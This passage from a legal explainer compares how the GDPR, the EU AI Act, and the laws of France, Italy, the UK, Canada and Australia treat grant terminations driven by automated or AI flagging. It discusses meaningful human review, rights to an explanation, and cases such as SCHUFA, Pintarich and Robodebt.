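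*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the main obstacle for an agency that hopes to avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign the decision. Lawyers usually call the ruling SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay loans and supplied the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal how much weight each factor carried, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

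The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right.

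The scholar could argue that the model's flag was the real decision, since the official approved every flag. The funder could answer that SCHUFA involved two separate organisations, whereas a single funder can explain its own flags. That answer would be weaker at NEH, where McDonald did not know how DOGE had produced the explanations. But DOGE also ended most of the unflagged grants, so a European court might doubt that the flags there determined the outcome.

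Even if the flag was not the decision, the official's approval may not count as human involvement. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This is close to the test of meaningful review inferred earlier from the NEH ruling and older US cases. The official in the example has the authority but can hardly consider all the relevant data by reading a summary for half a minute.

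The funder would then need one of the three exceptions. The contract exception is a poor fit because a funder can manage an award by having staff read the file. A statute could authorise the practice, but the court held that it would have to provide safeguards, including measures to minimise errors and the right to obtain human intervention, state one's view and challenge the decision.

The scholar must also show that the funder processed personal data, which should not be difficult. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both personal data, and a named scholar's proposal and the label attached to it are similar. The university has no such claim, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The professor who leads its project might have one if losing the award significantly affects her personally,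 for example by ending her job.

### What an explanation has to contain

A person subject to a fully automated decision can also ask how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and the CJEU was then asked what a proper one would be.

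The court recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it reached. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in terms the person can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

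Parts of this standard are easier to meet for a language model than for a credit score. The funder can tell the scholar what the prompt was and which paragraph the model received. It can also delete a word such as "inclusive" from the description, run the prompt several times and report whether the answer changes. Explaining how the model reached its answer is harder, because the one-line reason it generates with the answer does not necessarily describe that process. A funder that forwarded only that reason might not be explaining the procedure it actually applied.

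If a funder breaches a person's rights under the GDPR, that person can complain to the national data protection regulator, challenge the regulator's decision in court and claim compensation. Each EU country decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies. To recover a fellowship, the scholar would normally ask a national administrative court to cancel the termination, because the GDPR does not itself restore the award.

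### Would the EU AI Act cover grants?

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. An agency using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. These requirements are more specific than anything in the GDPR, but they probably do not apply to most grants.

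artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, a copy of the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not name grants. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim "essential public assistance benefits and services" for natural persons. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe these as benefits people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Recipients typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position. The examples include unemployment benefits, housing support and healthcare, but not research awards.

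The scholar could argue, though weakly, that a fellowship is her whole income for a year. This is true of some fellows, but funders award fellowships on merit rather than need. The university's position is weaker still, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes systems that assess companies' reimbursement claims from this category on the ground that the claimants are not natural persons.

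The entry on employment might help a researcher more. It covers systems used to make decisions on ending "work-related contractual relationships", and the draft guidelines extend this to some self-employed people whose situation is comparable to that of workers. If a university used a system to choose which grant-funded researchers to dismiss, that system would probably be high-risk. But a funder that ends an award is usually not the researcher's employer, and the guidelines define termination in terms of the employer's actions.

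A system on the high-risk list stays there even if a person signs off on its output. For example, the Commission treats software that flags suspicious benefit applications as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, even though a case handler investigates and decides whether there was fraud. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also concludes from the draft guidelines that human involvement does not change the classification, but is one of the duties that follow from it. M-25-21 takes a similar approach in the United States.

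The right to an explanation is also broader than the GDPR's in one respect. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, it applies to a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so a person does not have to prove that the decision was fully automated. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these duties on high-risk uses applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, the Act applies only after a significant design change, except that public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it is of little use before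 the 2027 date.

The grant agreement protects universities that hold the EU's own research grants. Under the standard agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, the funder must notify the beneficiary of its reasons before terminating a grant and allow 30 days for a response. These requirements would have given both grantees in the example a chance to correct the model's mistakes.

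### France: limits on algorithms and on taking grants back

France allows some fully automated administrative decisions. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, set out the conditions in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC). The agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm treated their case. It may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. If the person appeals to the agency, its reply may not be based solely on the algorithm.

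France's ban on self-revising algorithms may not apply to a language model with a fixed version, because the model does not rewrite its rules between grants. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle, because a funder can describe its prompt but cannot explain in detail how the model got from the grant description to the flag. A French court that treated the half-minute sign-off as a formality would therefore have good grounds to annul the termination of the scholar's grant. French law also requires an agency to state on the decision that it used an algorithm, and a fully automated decision about a person is void without that notice.

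France's strongest protection for grant recipients is a general rule that applies whether or not an agency uses software. Under the code that governs dealings between the public and the administration, an agency may cancel a decision that created rights only if the decision was unlawful, and only within four months of making it. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held in a 2010 case brought by the Indre chamber of commerce that awarding a subsidy creates rights for the recipient, as long as the recipient meets the subsidy's conditions. An agency can withdraw the money later if the recipient breaks those conditions, but a change in the agency's priorities does not count as a breach.

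These rules cover organisations as well as people. The university in the example could therefore win without mentioning the model, even if a panel of experts had spent a week confirming the flag. The agency should also have given both grantees reasons and a chance to respond in writing before cancelling their awards. But if the award is an administrative contract, French authorities can usually end it in the public interest as long as they pay compensation.

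### Italy: a person who can refute the machine

Italy's leading case arose from a national programme that used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to schools. Some teachers ended up far from home even though posts in the areas they preferred went to colleagues with lower rankings. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled against the education ministry, which had not shown how the algorithm reached these results.

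The court accepted that an agency may use algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion, but it set three conditions. People must be able to find out that the agency used an algorithm and understand how it works, even if the supplier wants to keep it confidential. The algorithm must not discriminate. The process must also include a person who can check, validate or refute the automated result.

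That last condition requires more than a signature. The official in the example had the power to refute a flag, but she could not do so from a summary. The scholar could therefore argue that the official was unable, in practice, to check the result. The court did not specify how much a reviewer has to read, so the funder could answer that the official was free to open any file she doubted.

The court drew the human-involvement condition partly from Article 22 of the GDPR, so there is some doubt whether a university could rely on that condition. Later legislation suggests that it could. Italy's 2023 public procurement code applies the same three principles to automated decisions about companies bidding for public contracts. A 2025 law on AI allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions and keeps a person solely responsible for each one.

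Italian law also limits the revocation of benefits. An agency may revoke a lasting decision if new reasons of public interest arise, but since 2014 it may not revoke an economic benefit merely because it has reassessed the original public interest. If a revocation harms the recipient, the agency must pay an indemnity. A new government and a grantee would disagree about whether the government's priorities are a new reason or only a reassessment of the original public interest. Judge Talwani faced a similar question about the American clause on agency priorities.

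### The United Kingdom: safeguards after the decision

In February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's copy of the GDPR's Article 22 with a weaker rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most such decisions are lawful as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

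In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removes the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where the decisions use special category data, which includes data revealing a person's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs. For such data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest.

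The Act does not define meaningful involvement. It requires decision-makers to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not qualify. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), says that review must be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. The official in the example would easily meet that standard but might well fail the ordinary one.

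Failing the ordinary test would not by itself make the scholar's termination unlawful. The funder could end the fellowship based on the model's flag and then give her a human review if she asked for one. The problem would be the funder's letter, which told her nothing about an automated decision or her right to contest it. She might also argue that the stricter rule applies because the flag revealed her politics or religion. That argument would be plausible for a theologian writing about her own faith, but not for a historian of plastics.

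The Act does not help the university, which would have to rely on the common law (the rules judges have developed). Those rules suit its case rather well. The leading case on rigid policies, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), was about grants to a company. The Board gave grants for industrial equipment but refused to pay for any item costing less than £25, which excluded gas cylinders on which British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a public body may adopt such a policy if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because the Board had listened to it, so the university would have a stronger case against a funder that approves every flag without inviting a reply.

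British courts also require the right person to decide. Under *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), officials may act in a minister's name, much as US agency staff may act for the head of an agency. But in *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a judge cancelled a refusal of planning permission because the housing minister had a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected, which in effect let the agriculture minister decide. McDonald's deference to DOGE was similar, and a British court would probably also have ruled against him.

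The UK courts do not appear to have settled whether an official may hand a decision to software. Parliament has expressly allowed this for some purposes. For example, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The need for such a provision suggests that a public body without one should be cautious.

A court that finds a breach can quash the termination and make the funder decide again. But since 2015, judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the breach. This rule could defeat a grantee whose funder was ending nearly every award anyway. The court may also treat the dispute as a private one if the award is a contract, as the Court of Appeal did in *Hampshire County Council v Supportways* (2006), a case about a provider of publicly funded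 housing support. Some British grantees are therefore in much the same position as Americans whose cases belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

### Canada: the required human role depends on the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, binds most federal departments. It covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them, so it would still cover the funder's model despite the half-minute sign-off. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that scores the system and assigns it one of four impact levels.

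| Level | Expected effect | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | No |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | No |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | Yes |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Yes |

The directive applies to grants. Its questionnaire lists "grants and contributions" among the economic interests that a decision may affect, and its impact levels cover the interests of organisations as well as individuals. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, Canada's nearest equivalent to the NEH for research, is the kind of federal body the directive covers.

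The choice of level could decide the case. A department might rate the loss of an award as Level II because it can restore the money, and then it would not need an official. The scholar would answer that she cannot get back the year she had set aside. That argument supports Level III, which requires human intervention during the process as well as a human final decision. But the official in the example did make the final decision, at least formally, and the directive sets no minimum time for making it. Its other requirements may help more. A department must test for bias, give notice that it is using automation, and explain the decision to those affected.

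A department that ignores the directive faces internal consequences, such as extra training or changes to its procedures. Grantees cannot sue on the directive alone, but they can ask the Federal Court to review a decision for unfairness or unreasonableness. Under *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019), an official's reasons must justify the result in light of the evidence and the stakes for the person. An unexplained flag would not meet that standard, whether the grantee was a scholar or a university.

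Canadian judges, however, have been reluctant to examine software's role in a decision that an official signed. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit complained that immigration staff had used Chinook, a tool for processing applications in bulk. The Federal Court found that an officer, not the software, had made the decision, and treated the tool as irrelevant to whether the process was fair. The scholar would need evidence that the official had merely adopted the software's flag.

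### Australia: was there a decision at all?

Australia has no general rule requiring a person to take part in an administrative decision, but one case suggests that a decision requires a mental process. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. After he paid, the tax office said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

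The Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so the letter expressed no decision. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that complex decisions made without human thought were quickly becoming normal and that agencies should not be legally able to disown them.

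The ruling hurt Pintarich because the letter was in his favour, but it could help a grantee whose termination letter was sent by software before any official had considered the award. The grantee could argue that nobody had ended it. In the example, the official did reach a conclusion about each award, however hastily, so *Pintarich* probably does not help. In some areas, including social security, Parliament has avoided the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as the responsible official's own.

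### Robodebt

Australia's best-known failure of automation was Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme that began in 2015. It compared people's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, with what they had reported every fortnight while receiving benefits. It spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference as a debt unless the person proved otherwise. Michigan's fraud system made the same kind of mistake with quarterly wages. Before Robodebt, Australian staff checked about 20,000 such cases a year, and at its peak the scheme sent that many notices in a week.

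In 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The Federal Court approved a class settlement in 2021 and found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

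A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal to ministers omitted this advice. Removing staff greatly increased the harm, because nobody contacted employers or noticed implausible results. But as in Michigan, even a careful official applying the averaging rule would have reached the same wrong result.

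Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear routes to review, and a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but does not appear to have enacted one. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must then describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions for which they use personal information in computer programs. This includes programs that contribute substantially and directly to a human decision. The scholar would learn from the policy that the funder uses such a tool, but not that the tool flagged her, and the reform does not require anyone to review the flag.

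Either grantee could ask a court to review the termination, but each would first have to show that the funder had acted under a statute. In *Griffith University v Tang* (2005), Australia's High Court refused to review a university's exclusion of a doctoral student because the decision did not get its legal force from the university's founding Act. A funder that ends an award under a grant agreement could make the same argument. If the court accepted it, the scholar and the university would be left with a claim for breach of contract.

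### The systems compared

The table covers public-law and data-protection rules only. If an award is a contract, its own terms may matter more than anything listed here.

| System | When a person must take part | What makes the review real | Does it protect the university? | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Significant decisions about people, with exceptions | Authority, competence and all the relevant data | No | Complaint, compensation, challenge in national courts |
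| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk uses, probably not most grants | Training, authority and awareness of automation bias | No, for benefits | Action by regulators, with fines if national law allows |
| France | When someone appeals a fully automated decision | The agency can explain the algorithm in detail | Yes, against late cancellation | Court annuls the decision |
| Italy | Whenever an agency uses an algorithm to decide | Ability to check, validate or refute the result | Probably | Court annuls the decision |
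| UK | Usually on request, after the decision | Not yet defined in detail | Only under the common law | Regulator acts, or court quashes unless the outcome would be the same |
| Canada | Impact Levels III and IV | A person makes the final decision | Yes | Internal measures, or court review of the decision |
| Australia | No general rule | A mental process of reaching a conclusion | Yes, if the decision is reviewable | Court sets the decision aside |
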